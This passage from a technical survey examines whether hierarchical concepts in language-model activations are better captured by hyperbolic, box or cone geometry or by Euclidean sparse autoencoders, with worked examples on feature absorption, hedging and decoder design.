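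This is good evidence that some curvature helps a small probe read syntax from BERT, but weaker evidence that BERT's own geometry is hyperbolic. The low-distortion theorems apply to unsquared hyperbolic distance, but this probe fits squared distance. The Poincaré probe also did better at classifying movie reviews as positive or negative (84.9% against 81.7% on layer 9), even though that task involves two opposite poles rather than a branching tree. Parse trees also differ from concept trees, which relate meanings across all sentences rather than words within one.

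In *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, a comparison from October 2026, Zhang, Ma and colleagues use probes to change a model's behavior. They start from the idea that the solution to a math problem branches at the few tokens where the model is unsure what comes next. They train a probe to map activations into a Poincaré ball so that more uncertain states lie farther from a chosen point on the boundary. Whenever the model is unsure, they move its activation towards that point and let the model continue.

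The test used three models and two sets of math problems. The hyperbolic probe raised average accuracy by 0.64 points, correcting 93 wrong answers and making 64 correct answers wrong. A Euclidean probe trained in the same way lowered accuracy by 0.21 points, correcting 73 answers and making 85 wrong. The hyperbolic probe's average gain was 0.50 points when two more of its training runs were included.

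The experiment doesn't test whether the activations form a tree, because the probe is trained only on amounts of uncertainty, not on which steps branch from which. Zhang and colleagues point to a simpler difference. In the ball, the direction towards the boundary point depends on where the activation is, while the corresponding Euclidean direction is the same everywhere. Other curved functions that have nothing to do with hierarchy also have directions that depend on position.

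### Circles and surfaces

Some concepts have an order that a tree can't represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote sentences that differ mainly in one quantity, such as the day of the week, and examined the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The weekdays again formed a ring. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness along the other dimension. The activations also varied smoothly with age and temperature. The paper calls such shapes concept manifolds.

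The model uses at least some of these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. They found similar effects for colors and temperatures.

An evenly spaced ring of weekdays is far from tree-like. Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday almost form a square, which gives the score of 0.40 in the table above. A concept tree can list the seven days as children of "day of the week", but it puts all siblings at the same distance from one another, so it doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday and far from Thursday.

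Bhalla and colleagues propose a broader version of the sum of directions:

x = Σ f_i(m_i)

Each m_i is a position on one manifold, such as a point on the ring of weekdays, and f_i places that manifold in activation space. The sum includes only the few manifolds that matter for a given input. If every manifold is a straight ray, it reduces to the usual sum of directions.

An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of atoms that span the space containing the manifold, with activations that vary smoothly along it. It can also tile the manifold with atoms that are each active on only one part. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, in which many redundant atoms are active together and no single atom has a clear meaning.

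Researchers could easily mistake tiling for a hierarchy. If a small dictionary covers the temperature curve with one atom for "cold" and one for "hot", a larger dictionary may divide each stretch into several shorter ones. They would see feature splitting, although the curve has no branches. The pattern of which latents tend to fire together, and which tend not to, can help identify such cases. On artificial data with known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues used this pattern to sort atoms into the correct groups without labels.

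### Features with several parents

Hierarchies are not always trees. Only 2.7% of WordNet nouns have more than one direct parent, but every noun below one of them also has more than one path to the top of the hierarchy. "Setter", for example, has more than one path because it is below "dog", which has more than one direct parent.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, built an SAE that allows any number of parents. For each latent, it compares whole sets of candidate parents, including the empty set, instead of judging one link at a time. To accept a set, the method requires three things:

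- All the parents must usually be active when the child is.
- Their combined contribution to the reconstruction must resemble the child's contribution, and do so better than competing sets.
- The child must still reduce the reconstruction error when added to its parents.

The method then uses the resulting graph to add a term to the training loss. After more training, it chooses all the parent sets again, and the cycle repeats until the graph and the atoms stop changing much.

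In a toy test, Shen and colleagues generated data from 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. Their SAE found every parent set and rejected all 32 false candidates, such as grandparents and features that were merely correlated. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE and the feature forest from *From Atoms to Trees* each found only two of the eight single parents and none of the eight pairs. A standard SAE recovered all 24 features, so recovering the features doesn't guarantee recovering the parent links between them.

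On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the method produced this mixture from 30,718 active features:

| Place in the graph | Share of features |
|---|---|
| No parents and no children | 64.8% |
| Children but no parents | 12.1% |
| One parent | 17.6% |
| Several parents | 5.4% |

Among the features with any parent, 23.6% had several. One such feature fires on references to an appellant, the person who appeals a court decision. Its three parents fire on appellate language, forms of the word "appeal", and terms for the parties to a lawsuit. All three were active in 442 of the child's 484 activations. The child was active in 442 of the 448 cases where all three parents fired together, but in at most 38% of any single parent's activations. The child is therefore close to the overlap of its parents, as in a box embedding, and assigning it to only one of them would lose most of what identifies it.

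The evidence for the graph as a whole is more mixed. Shen and colleagues tested samples of relations on new data, checking whether prediction was stable, whether the child made an independent contribution, and whether the relation made sense in meaning. Of the relations sampled from the graph, 69.6% passed all three checks, compared with 51.1% for the feature forest and 40.6% for a graph added to a standard SAE after training. The first two checks closely resemble the rules used to build the graph, so they favor the method. The check on meaning is more independent. A language model judged the relations without knowing which method produced them, and it accepted 75% of those with several parents.

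The method also improved the dictionary by other measures. Its rate of feature absorption was 9.2%, compared with 51.4% for the standard SAE. In a test on first letters, removing the most relevant latent changed the model's output by 21% more on average.

Structural training helps create the relations in the final graph. The graph that the method built before this training had 3,125 features with parents, and the final graph had 7,091. The share of these features with multiple parents hardly changed, from 25.0% to 23.6%, so the training didn't cause the departure from a tree structure. The exact shares depend on the thresholds that Shen and colleagues chose, but with these thresholds more than three quarters of the features have no parent.

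## Whether absorption comes from the geometry or from the sparsity penalty

Feature absorption is the best-documented way in which dictionaries misrepresent hierarchies. It happens even when the features are perpendicular directions that fit into Euclidean space perfectly, so it need not come from an inability of Euclidean directions to represent one concept inside another. The usual sparsity penalty penalizes a parent and its child separately, so a single latent that covers both incurs a smaller penalty.

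### Measuring absorption with first letters

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on a task with clear answers, naming a word's first letter. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the model's activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to detect it from the activation, then found the SAE latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. No SAE matched the probes' accuracy. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents missed many words but were rarely wrong when they fired. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed few words but were often wrong when they fired.

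The latent for "short" fires on that word in place of the main S latent. Its atom has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing this latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the atom before zeroing the latent, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore using the part of the "short" atom that represents the parent.

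Their absorption rate is the share of absorbed words among those the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if none of the letter's main latents fires on it and one other latent, whose atom points at least slightly in the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. This undercounts absorption because it ignores cases where several latents together replace the parent or where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, avoids that problem by measuring how much each latent contributes to the probe's score instead of removing latents.

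Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It showed no clear pattern across layers, but it was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Both trends make sense if sparsity is the cause. A wider dictionary has more room for latents as specific as "short", and a tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of using one fewer.

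### The saving from a merged latent

A small example shows where the incentive comes from. Let a be the direction for "animal" and d the direction for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. The two are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal that isn't a dog and have activation a, while 5% mention a dog and have activation a + d. The other 75% contain neither direction.

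A faithful dictionary has the atoms a and d. Its code is (1, 0) for other animals and (1, 1) for dogs. A merged dictionary keeps a but replaces d with (a + d)/√2, which also has length 1. Its code is (1, 0) for other animals and (0, √2) for dogs. An encoder with the rows a − d and √2 d produces this code, because the −d in the first row turns the "animal" latent off whenever d is present.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. The expected L1 cost, which is the average sum of the latents, is

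faithful: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

merged: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27

Merging lowers the expected number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25, so an L1 penalty of any size favors the merged dictionary. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but merging frees one of its k places for another feature.

Training can also reach the merged dictionary gradually. If the child's atom takes over a fraction δ of the parent, the latents on a dog input add up to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This sum falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result, but their merged atom is longer than 1, which lowers the L1 penalty further, to 0.25.

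The features in this example are perfectly linear. The activations 0, a and a + d are also an exact edge-vector embedding of a chain from the root to "animal" to "dog", with squared distances of 1 for each step and 2 for the whole path. Absorption can therefore occur without any distortion that hyperbolic space could remove.

Trained SAEs behaved the same way in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments, which used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent and still recovered the two unrelated features. The features were perpendicular in both cases, so the change came from the hierarchy. A variant of the TopK SAE also absorbed the parent in a similar test. Absorption also occurred without strict implication. When 5% of the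 child's occurrences lacked the parent, the parent latent's activation still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

An incentive to merge doesn't guarantee that training will find the merged dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) trained SAEs on 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions and varied how many of them formed parent–child pairs. None of the 3,500 training runs recovered all the features, and none produced a merged atom, even when every feature belonged to a pair. In the main set of 200 runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and most of their atoms didn't match any feature.

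This result gives a reason not to use the minimum of an SAE's loss to predict what the SAE will learn. It is not evidence for a geometric cause, because these features were also linear and the share of pairs made little difference. An SAE without a recognizable "animal" latent also can't show absorption in the usual sense. Plascencia suggests that crowding may partly explain why the result differs from earlier toy experiments, since about eight features were active at once.

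### When the parent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact threshold for absorption, but it uses the word for almost the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues describe, where a child's latent takes over from its parent's. In *HiPACE*, the parent's atom takes over from its children's, so the dictionary represents "fruit" but loses the difference between apples and pears.

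Each child in the HiPACE model has the direction v + αr. Here v is the parent's direction, r is a direction that belongs to that child alone, and α measures how distinct the children are. Suppose k children are active at once and the loss charges λ for every active latent. Coding each child separately costs λk and leaves no error. Coding only the parent costs λ but loses all k private directions, which adds an error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when λ exceeds

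λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With only one active child there is no threshold, because both codes use one latent and only the code that uses the child's latent is exact. The kind of absorption Chanin and colleagues describe happens in exactly this case, and *HiPACE* acknowledges in an appendix that the theorem doesn't predict it.

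The same penalty calculation still helps to explain absorption. A faithful code would use the parent's atom and one private direction for each of the k active children, for a penalty of λ(k + 1). That is always λ more than coding the children alone, so the faithful code never has the lowest penalty. The penalty favors dropping the parent below the threshold and dropping the children above it.

In artificial data, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. But the formula was derived from the same two losses that this test compares, so the test mostly checks the arithmetic. Trained TopK SAEs, which are a better test, switched from child to parent coding within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept the parent's atom alongside the children's private directions.

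The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues took families of nouns from WordNet and measured how much better the SAE's atoms matched the parent than the children. As predicted, this gap was larger for families with a lower estimated threshold. In families not used to design the measure, the correlation between gap and threshold was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. But they developed this measure after their preregistered test had failed, with a correlation of +0.41 when it needed to be −0.6 or lower. They also estimated the threshold from the number of children in a family, not the number active at once. When they edited the model's activations, adding the parent's direction had the same median effect on the output as adding a child's.

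### A penalty that looks at one input at a time

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, blame absorption on sparsity rules that consider each input separately. When an SAE encodes a dog, the penalty takes no account of the "animal" latent's use on cats and owls. Their remedy, cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch of inputs. It pairs each latent i with the latent j whose atom is most similar, and charges

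ρ² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two atoms, or zero if the cosine is negative, and Z_i is the list of latent i's values across the batch.

In a batch of 100 inputs from the earlier example, 5 are dogs and 20 are other animals. The two lists have lengths √25 and √5 in the faithful dictionary, which add up to 7.24, and √20 and √10 in the merged dictionary, which add up to 7.63. The faithful dictionary now has the smaller sum, although its L1 penalty is still higher (30 against 27.1). The factor ρ² adds to the faithful dictionary's advantage, because it is zero for perpendicular atoms and 0.5 for the merged atom and its parent.

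Without that factor, the faithful dictionary would have a lower penalty only if the parent appeared more often without the child than with it. Jin and colleagues derive a more general condition under which their penalty discourages absorption, and it held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they examined.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, make a similar diagnosis for images. A vision model has one activation for each patch of an image, and a standard SAE's loss stays the same if you shuffle the patches. A latent for staircases can therefore skip patches in the middle of a staircase without any penalty for the gaps. Their SAE uses neighboring patches in its encoder and loss, but its decoder still adds up ordinary atoms. It recovered artificial concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, but lost some fine detail when reconstructing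 real activations. These gaps can arise without a hierarchy, but the fix again leaves the space Euclidean.

### Absorption rates and their costs

Jin and colleagues compared several SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, allowing 100 active latents on average. Batch TopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of each input. OrtSAE adds a penalty on atoms that point in similar directions. The last column measures how well the model's output is preserved when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than deleting the activation. The figures are averages of five training runs, except those for TopK, which come from a single run.

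| SAE | Absorption rate | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 26.8% | 96.20% |
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 96.21% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 96.15% |
| Batch TopK with C²R | 6.6% | 96.28% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 3.6% | 95.97% |

The Matryoshka SAE has the lowest absorption rate. Jin and colleagues argue that it reconstructs less accurately as a result, but here the difference is only about a quarter of a percentage point, and at layer 20 it preserved the model's output as well as C²R did. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the margin of error. OrtSAE's result also shows that the angles between atoms matter, since a merged atom is only 45 degrees from its parent. But changing those angles doesn't require a different space.

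Absorption rates vary greatly between models. A Batch TopK SAE had a rate of 14.7% on Llama-3-8B but only 0.7% on Qwen3-8B. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Shen and colleagues' baseline, a standard SAE one layer later in Gemma-2-2B, had about twice the rate of the TopK SAE in the table.

Lower absorption can bring a different error, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents for both parent and child will mix some of the child into the parent's atom. Suppose the earlier example has room for only one atom. With a alone, the average squared error is 0.05, because the reconstruction of every dog loses d. Tilting the atom to a + 0.24d, rescaled to length 1, lowers the error to 0.038. An SAE trained with the same frequencies learned almost this mixture, about one part child to four parts parent. Hedging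 comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from sparsity. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as before.

This explains both the strength and the weakness of Matryoshka SAEs. If the smallest dictionary contains "animal" but not "dog", turning "animal" off on dogs raises that dictionary's error from 0.05 to 0.10, so absorption no longer lowers the loss. But the tilted atom has the lowest error. *Feature Hedging* reports much more hedging in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, and the smallest dictionary in Jin and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE has 2,048. Some hedging remained even at 65,536 latents. Adjusting the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss gave a better balance between absorption and hedging but didn't eliminate either.

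Hedging could also affect the results from Pythia-160m, and the evidence HiPACE gives against it doesn't rule it out. HiPACE reports that the latents' encoder rows and atoms point in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.94. But hedging tilts the row and the atom by about the same amount, so it wouldn't lower that cosine. Absorption would lower it, because in the merged dictionary the row a − d and the atom a have a cosine of only 0.71.

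### Whether another space would remove the incentive

With no hyperbolic SAE for language models to test, the two-feature example is the best available guide to what a different geometry would do. Plot the activations with their amount of a on the first axis and their amount of d on the second, so that other animals are at (1, 0) and dogs are at (1, 1). A box dictionary can represent the hierarchy with these boxes:

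animal: [0.5, 1.5] × [−0.5, 1.5]

dog: [0.5, 1.5] × [0.5, 1.5]

The "dog" box lies inside the "animal" box, so dogs activate both latents and the expected number of active latents is 0.30. Shrinking "animal" to [0.5, 1.5] × [−0.5, 0.5] excludes the dogs and lowers this number to 0.25. If the "dog" latent can reconstruct the whole activation, a penalty on active latents will favor the smaller box, even though boxes can represent the nesting.

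Order embeddings seem to offer more protection, but only with suitable axes. If the axes are a and d, a quadrant that contains (1, 0) must also contain (1, 1). But a dictionary learns its own axes, and if one of them is a − d, a quadrant could include the other animals and exclude the dogs.

Hyperbolic cones have the same problem if each active concept adds to the penalty. A hyperbolic dictionary could avoid this by activating only "dog" and inferring "animal" because the point for "dog" lies in the cone for "animal". The penalty would then be lower because "animal" isn't counted, and a Euclidean dictionary with a stored link from "dog" to "animal" could make the same inference. Cones also don't guarantee that a parent is active when its child is, as the results of Uyterlinde and colleagues' concept bottleneck model show.

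The table compares penalties on the faithful and merged dictionaries. "Ancestors free" means the penalty excludes an active latent if one of its descendants is also active. The last row uses the largest-entry version of Jenatton and colleagues' tree penalty, with the merged latent as a child of "animal".

| Penalty | Faithful | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
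| L1, ancestors free | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Number of active latents, ancestors free | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tree penalty | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Exempting an active latent's ancestors from the penalty makes L1 favor the faithful dictionary over the absorbing one. If the penalty counts latents instead, the two dictionaries tie, and training would need something else to favor the faithful one, such as C²R's batch penalty. All of these rules work with ordinary Euclidean atoms, provided the dictionary records each latent's parent. Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE already uses a similar rule, since its limit on active latents applies only to the top level and doesn't count children.

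The tree penalty has a loophole: if the merged latent has no parent in the tree, its dictionary's penalty is only 0.27, which is lower than the faithful dictionary's. A hyperbolic or box dictionary that used this penalty would have the same loophole unless something forced the merged latent's cone or box to lie inside the one for "animal".

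## Whether a curved or region-based dictionary can be faithful to the network

Even a hyperbolic or box dictionary without absorption would have to describe a network that adds ordinary vectors and reads them mostly through linear maps. (Most models also rescale the activation to a standard length before each reading.)

A curved or region-based dictionary is faithful to the network only if it correctly predicts the effects of edits. Removing "dog" from the code, for example, must change the activation so that the model behaves as if the text weren't about a dog. Researchers may instead claim that the dictionary reconstructs activations, which requires a decoder with a small error, or only that it displays how concepts relate, which requires no decoder. Such a display can correctly show that every dog is an animal whether or not the network uses that fact in its computation.

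### Building a hyperbolic dictionary

The usual route into hyperbolic space and back goes through the tangent space at the origin, which works like a flat map of the Earth centered on the North Pole. Directions and distances from the center are correct, but other distances are not. For a Poincaré ball with curvature −c, the exponential map takes a vector v from this flat space into the ball, and the logarithmic map takes a point y back:

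exp₀(v) = tanh(√c‖v‖) · v / (√c‖v‖)

log₀(y) = artanh(√c‖y‖) · y / (√c‖y‖)

Both maps change only the length of a vector. With c = 1, the activation (2, 1.1), which has length 2.28, maps to (0.86, 0.47), which has length 0.98. Given the rounding limit that Mishne and colleagues calculated, an activation of length 100 would need c below about 0.04.

Suppose each atom is a point pᵢ in the ball, and write dᵢ = log₀(pᵢ) for its vector in the tangent space. The dictionary then works in four steps:

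1. It maps the activation into the ball: h = exp₀(x).
2. An encoder computes the latents fᵢ from h.
3. The decoder adds the atoms in the tangent space and maps the sum into the ball: ĥ = exp₀(Σ fᵢdᵢ).
4. It maps the result back to activation space: x̂ = log₀(ĥ).

The logarithm in step 4 undoes the exponential in step 3, which leaves

x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Apart from the missing bias, this is the ordinary linear decoder in He and colleagues' equations. *What Survives Composition?* (Alvarado, 2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks, shows that whole networks can reduce to Euclidean ones in the same way. If every layer maps its input to the tangent space at the same point, applies a Euclidean function there and maps the result back, the maps between layers cancel and the hidden computation is Euclidean.

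Curvature can still affect training. If the loss measures reconstruction error by hyperbolic distance, the same sideways error increases the loss more the farther the point is from the center. The dictionary may therefore learn different atoms, but it still adds them as ordinary vectors.

Computer vision researchers met this problem earlier, with data that lie on curved spaces. Harandi, Hartley and colleagues (2014), in *Extrinsic Methods for Coding and Dictionary Learning on Grassmann Manifolds*, explain that a single fixed tangent space turns dictionary learning into its Euclidean counterpart, and that the solution depends on where the researcher puts the base point. They also describe an alternative that uses the tangent space at each data point x and looks for weights that minimize

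‖Σ wᵢ log_x(pᵢ)‖², with Σ wᵢ = 1

The weights must add up to 1, because otherwise setting them all to zero would give a perfect score. But this constraint fits an SAE badly, because latents have to vary freely in strength. Even in flat space, two atoms a and d with weights that add up to 1 can reach only the line through them, which doesn't contain a + d. To reach a + d, the dictionary would need a third atom at the origin, with a weight of −1. *On A Nonlinear Generalization of Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning* (2013) motivates dictionaries for curved spaces with data that have no global vector-space structure. A transformer's activations do have that structure, and the network uses it whenever it adds a layer's output to the residual stream.

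### Adding inside the ball

A hyperbolic dictionary can avoid the collapse by combining atoms inside the ball. The standard operation for this is Möbius addition, which for c = 1 is

x ⊕ y = [(1 + 2x·y + ‖y‖²)x + (1 − ‖x‖²)y] / (1 + 2x·y + ‖x‖²‖y‖²)

Alvarado gives the example (1/2, 0) ⊕ (0, 1/2) = (10/17, 6/17). Reversing the order gives (6/17, 10/17).

The first point stands for "animal" and the second for what distinguishes dogs. The table shows the results after log₀ maps them back to activation space. It also shows how the reconstruction changes when a researcher removes "dog" from the code.

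| Way of combining the atoms | Reconstruction | Change when "dog" is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum in the tangent space | (0.55, 0.55) | (0, −0.55) |
| Möbius addition, "animal" first | (0.72, 0.43) | (−0.17, −0.43) |
| Möbius addition, "dog" first | (0.43, 0.72) | (0.12, −0.72) |

A dictionary that combines atoms by Möbius addition therefore makes different predictions from a linear one. Removing "dog" also changes the "animal" coordinate, and the order of the terms determines whether it falls or rises. With three or more atoms, the result generally also depends on how they are grouped.

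A designer could fix the order, for instance by adding parents before their children, but the network's sums don't depend on order. Adding the outputs of two attention heads in reverse leaves the residual stream unchanged, apart from rounding. A Möbius decoder might still reconstruct activations well after training, but its order would come from the dictionary's design rather than from the network.

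Averages inside hyperbolic space don't depend on order, but they lose information about depth. Alvarado compares two ways of averaging a pair of points that are equally far from the center. If the points are at distance 3 in perpendicular directions, their average in the tangent space is at distance 2.12, while their hyperbolic midpoint is at distance 0.87. The midpoint stays within 0.88 of the center however far the points move outward in those directions.

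Taking the midpoint of two concepts suits a task such as finding their common ancestor, but it is a poor way to combine atoms. A red setter is more specific than either "red" or "setter", whereas their midpoint would lie closer to the center, where general concepts belong.

### Regions without a decoder

A more basic problem with boxes and cones is that, although they can show which concepts apply to an activation, they don't provide a vector to add for each concept.

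The point (2.5, 3) lies in all three of the earlier boxes, so its code is "animal, dog, pet". That code fits every point in the boxes' overlap, [2, 3] × [2, 5], equally well. Adding the centers of the three boxes gives (10.5, 11), which is outside all of them. The center of the overlap, (2.5, 3.5), is a better reconstruction, but it isn't a sum of one vector per concept, so what "dog" contributes depends on which other boxes are in the code. Cones are harder still, because they extend to the boundary and have no center.

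A region can have a decoder if the dictionary stores more than its boundary. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into as many as 32,000 Gaussian regions. Each region k has a center μₖ and ten directions of variation, which form the columns of a matrix Wₖ. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖzₖ)

Here Rₖ(x) is the probability that the activation belongs to region k, and zₖ gives its position within the region. As Shafran and colleagues point out, this is again one matrix multiplied by a code. The regions change how the encoder computes coefficients, but the decoder still adds vectors.

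These regions do well in tests that edit the model's activations. One benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a fact, such as a city's continent, and change the model's answer by changing that part. The regions beat SAEs by 4 to 15 percentage points in all eight comparisons on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to the benchmark's training data, which may explain some of the advantage.

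The regions also usually worked better than SAE atoms for steering. Shafran and colleagues replaced an activation x with (1 − α)x + αμ, which reaches the region's center μ at α = 1, whereas adding a multiple of an SAE atom has no natural stopping point. The median steering score roughly doubled on Gemma, although prompting the model worked better than either method.

But the regions don't form a hierarchy. The probabilities Rₖ add up to 1, so the regions for "dog" and "animal" would have to split the probability for an activation that belongs to both. The method provides a decoder, but it no longer lets the "dog" region sit inside the "animal" region, which is what made regions attractive for hierarchies.

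*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) connects regions to how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. An activation for part of a rabbit might be the sum of three points, one each from regions for animal categories, positions in the image and depth in the scene.

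This is a good argument for regions as parts of a sum, but it doesn't provide a fixed dictionary. The vectors a head averages come from the current input, so the hull changes from image to image. In a test on the vision model DINOv2, ten corner points per image were enough to match an SAE's reconstruction. The paper presents its results as compatible with the hypothesis, not as proof of it.

### A linear decoder with a map on top

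A compromise is to train an ordinary SAE first and organize its atoms afterwards. A researcher could count how often each pair of latents fires together, then assign each latent a box so that the overlaps between boxes match those frequencies. Or they could fit points in hyperbolic space to the angles between atoms. The decoder stays linear, so reconstructions and edits work as before.

The best argument for this approach is that it can show relations that are hard to see in a list. A dictionary with 36,864 latents has almost 680 million pairs, too many to inspect. A map could show at a glance that one latent's region lies inside two others, and so suggest which edits to try. The map can be useful in this way without copying the network's computations.

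*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps a dictionary of that size for the small language model SmolLM2. The map has several levels of detail, although each is an ordinary flat plot. A user can start with a broad group of latents for symbols and markers, then zoom in to separate programming tokens from list separators.

The structure of such maps may come from the analyst instead of the model. Marcílio-Jr and Eler asked a language model to describe each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, then arranged the latents by the similarity of their descriptions. They didn't use the atoms or their co-activations. Two latents can therefore be neighbors because their descriptions use similar words, even if the network never uses them together.

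This can go wrong. For example, at least part of the map's group for placeholder markers probably reflects the prompt for the descriptions. That prompt marked each activating token with double angle brackets. Several descriptions mention those brackets, and the group includes them.

Co-activations are closer to the model, but the result still depends on the SAE. Grandien and colleagues built graphs from co-activations, and in one setting with an MP-SAE, two of three training runs produced a single parent–child group and the third produced an empty graph.

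Testing a map with edits helps only if the map isn't too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests of the claim that a network carries out some algorithm. The researcher transforms an activation with an invertible map, replaces the part that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables, and transforms the result back. The claim passes if the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would.

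Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be made to appear to implement any algorithm if the right nonlinear map is chosen. In one experiment, language models with random, untrained weights appeared to perfectly implement an algorithm for working out which person a sentence refers to.

This result counts against learning a powerful nonlinear map from activations to a tree and then treating successful edits as evidence that the tree was in the network. It doesn't rule out the exponential map, which has only one adjustable number, c. It is safer to fix the map first and then edit, as Sakata and colleagues did when they changed a city's country and checked its continent.

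### Models trained in hyperbolic space

Defenders of hyperbolic tools can reply that these objections concern Euclidean networks. If a model's layers combine points in hyperbolic space, a linear decoder uses the wrong operation. A faithful decoder would use the same rule as the model, whether that is Möbius addition or a hyperbolic average.

Alvarado describes HELM, a family of language models with hyperbolic layers and up to a billion parameters. On the knowledge test MMLU, a version with 115 million parameters scored 25.6% and a Euclidean model of the same size scored 23.4%. On a test of common sense, the HELM model scored 20.3% and the Euclidean model 20.9%. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and 20% on the common-sense test, so these results are weak evidence about either geometry.

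Researchers are also developing tools to explain hyperbolic networks, including Uyterlinde and colleagues' concept bottleneck model. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, September 2026) adapts a method that divides a prediction's score among the parts of the input, working backward layer by layer.

They found that the same network can get different explanations depending on whether it is implemented with the Poincaré ball or the Lorentz model, even though switching between them doesn't change any prediction. Suppose log₀ receives the point (0.2, 0.1) and each coordinate of its output has a relevance of 1. One existing rule gives half of the relevance to the vector and half to the factor that rescales it, then divides the second half among the coordinates in proportion to their squares. In the Poincaré version, the input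 coordinates get relevances of 1.3 and 0.7. In the Lorentz version, which rescales the vector twice, they get 1.45 and 0.55.

Xiong and colleagues instead give all the relevance to the vector, so both versions produce 1 and 1. On a handwritten-digit classifier, their rule matched the accuracy of integrated gradients, a standard method, and was about 80 times faster. On color photographs, it was the best at finding pixels that were enough to preserve a prediction, but removing its top-ranked pixels lowered the model's confidence less than removing random ones.

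The rule covers only maps centered on the origin, and it passes relevance through them unchanged. This makes sense for the digit classifier, whose exponential and logarithmic maps cancel except where it adds biases. The rule doesn't yet explain a network that combines hidden states away from the origin in hyperbolic space, and it explains predictions by input features such as pixels, not by a dictionary of concepts.

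Some models trained in hyperbolic space may not need special interpretability tools. In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) trained four such models, including MERU and HyCoCLIP, on about three million captioned images. The curvature was learned, and in all four models it fell to the minimum allowed, c = 0.1, within the first tenth of training. At that curvature, a small sideways step at distance 1 from the center is only 1.7% longer than in flat space.

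Removing the exponential map from the trained models changed their average classification scores by less than 0.1 percentage points and their average retrieval scores by less than 0.3. Byrman and colleagues also removed it from the original MERU and HyCoCLIP models, which were trained on much more data, and again found almost no effect.

They then trained Euclidean versions from scratch with the same data and hierarchy losses, which is close to the comparison Uyterlinde and colleagues had called for. The Euclidean versions had slightly better average classification scores in six of eight cases, and they placed general and specific items at distances from the center similar to those in the hyperbolic versions. Each comparison used only one training run, so the small differences in scores don't show that either geometry is better. But the results make it likely that the hierarchy in HyCoCLIP,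 on which Uyterlinde and colleagues built their concept bottleneck model, comes from its training losses and not from curvature.

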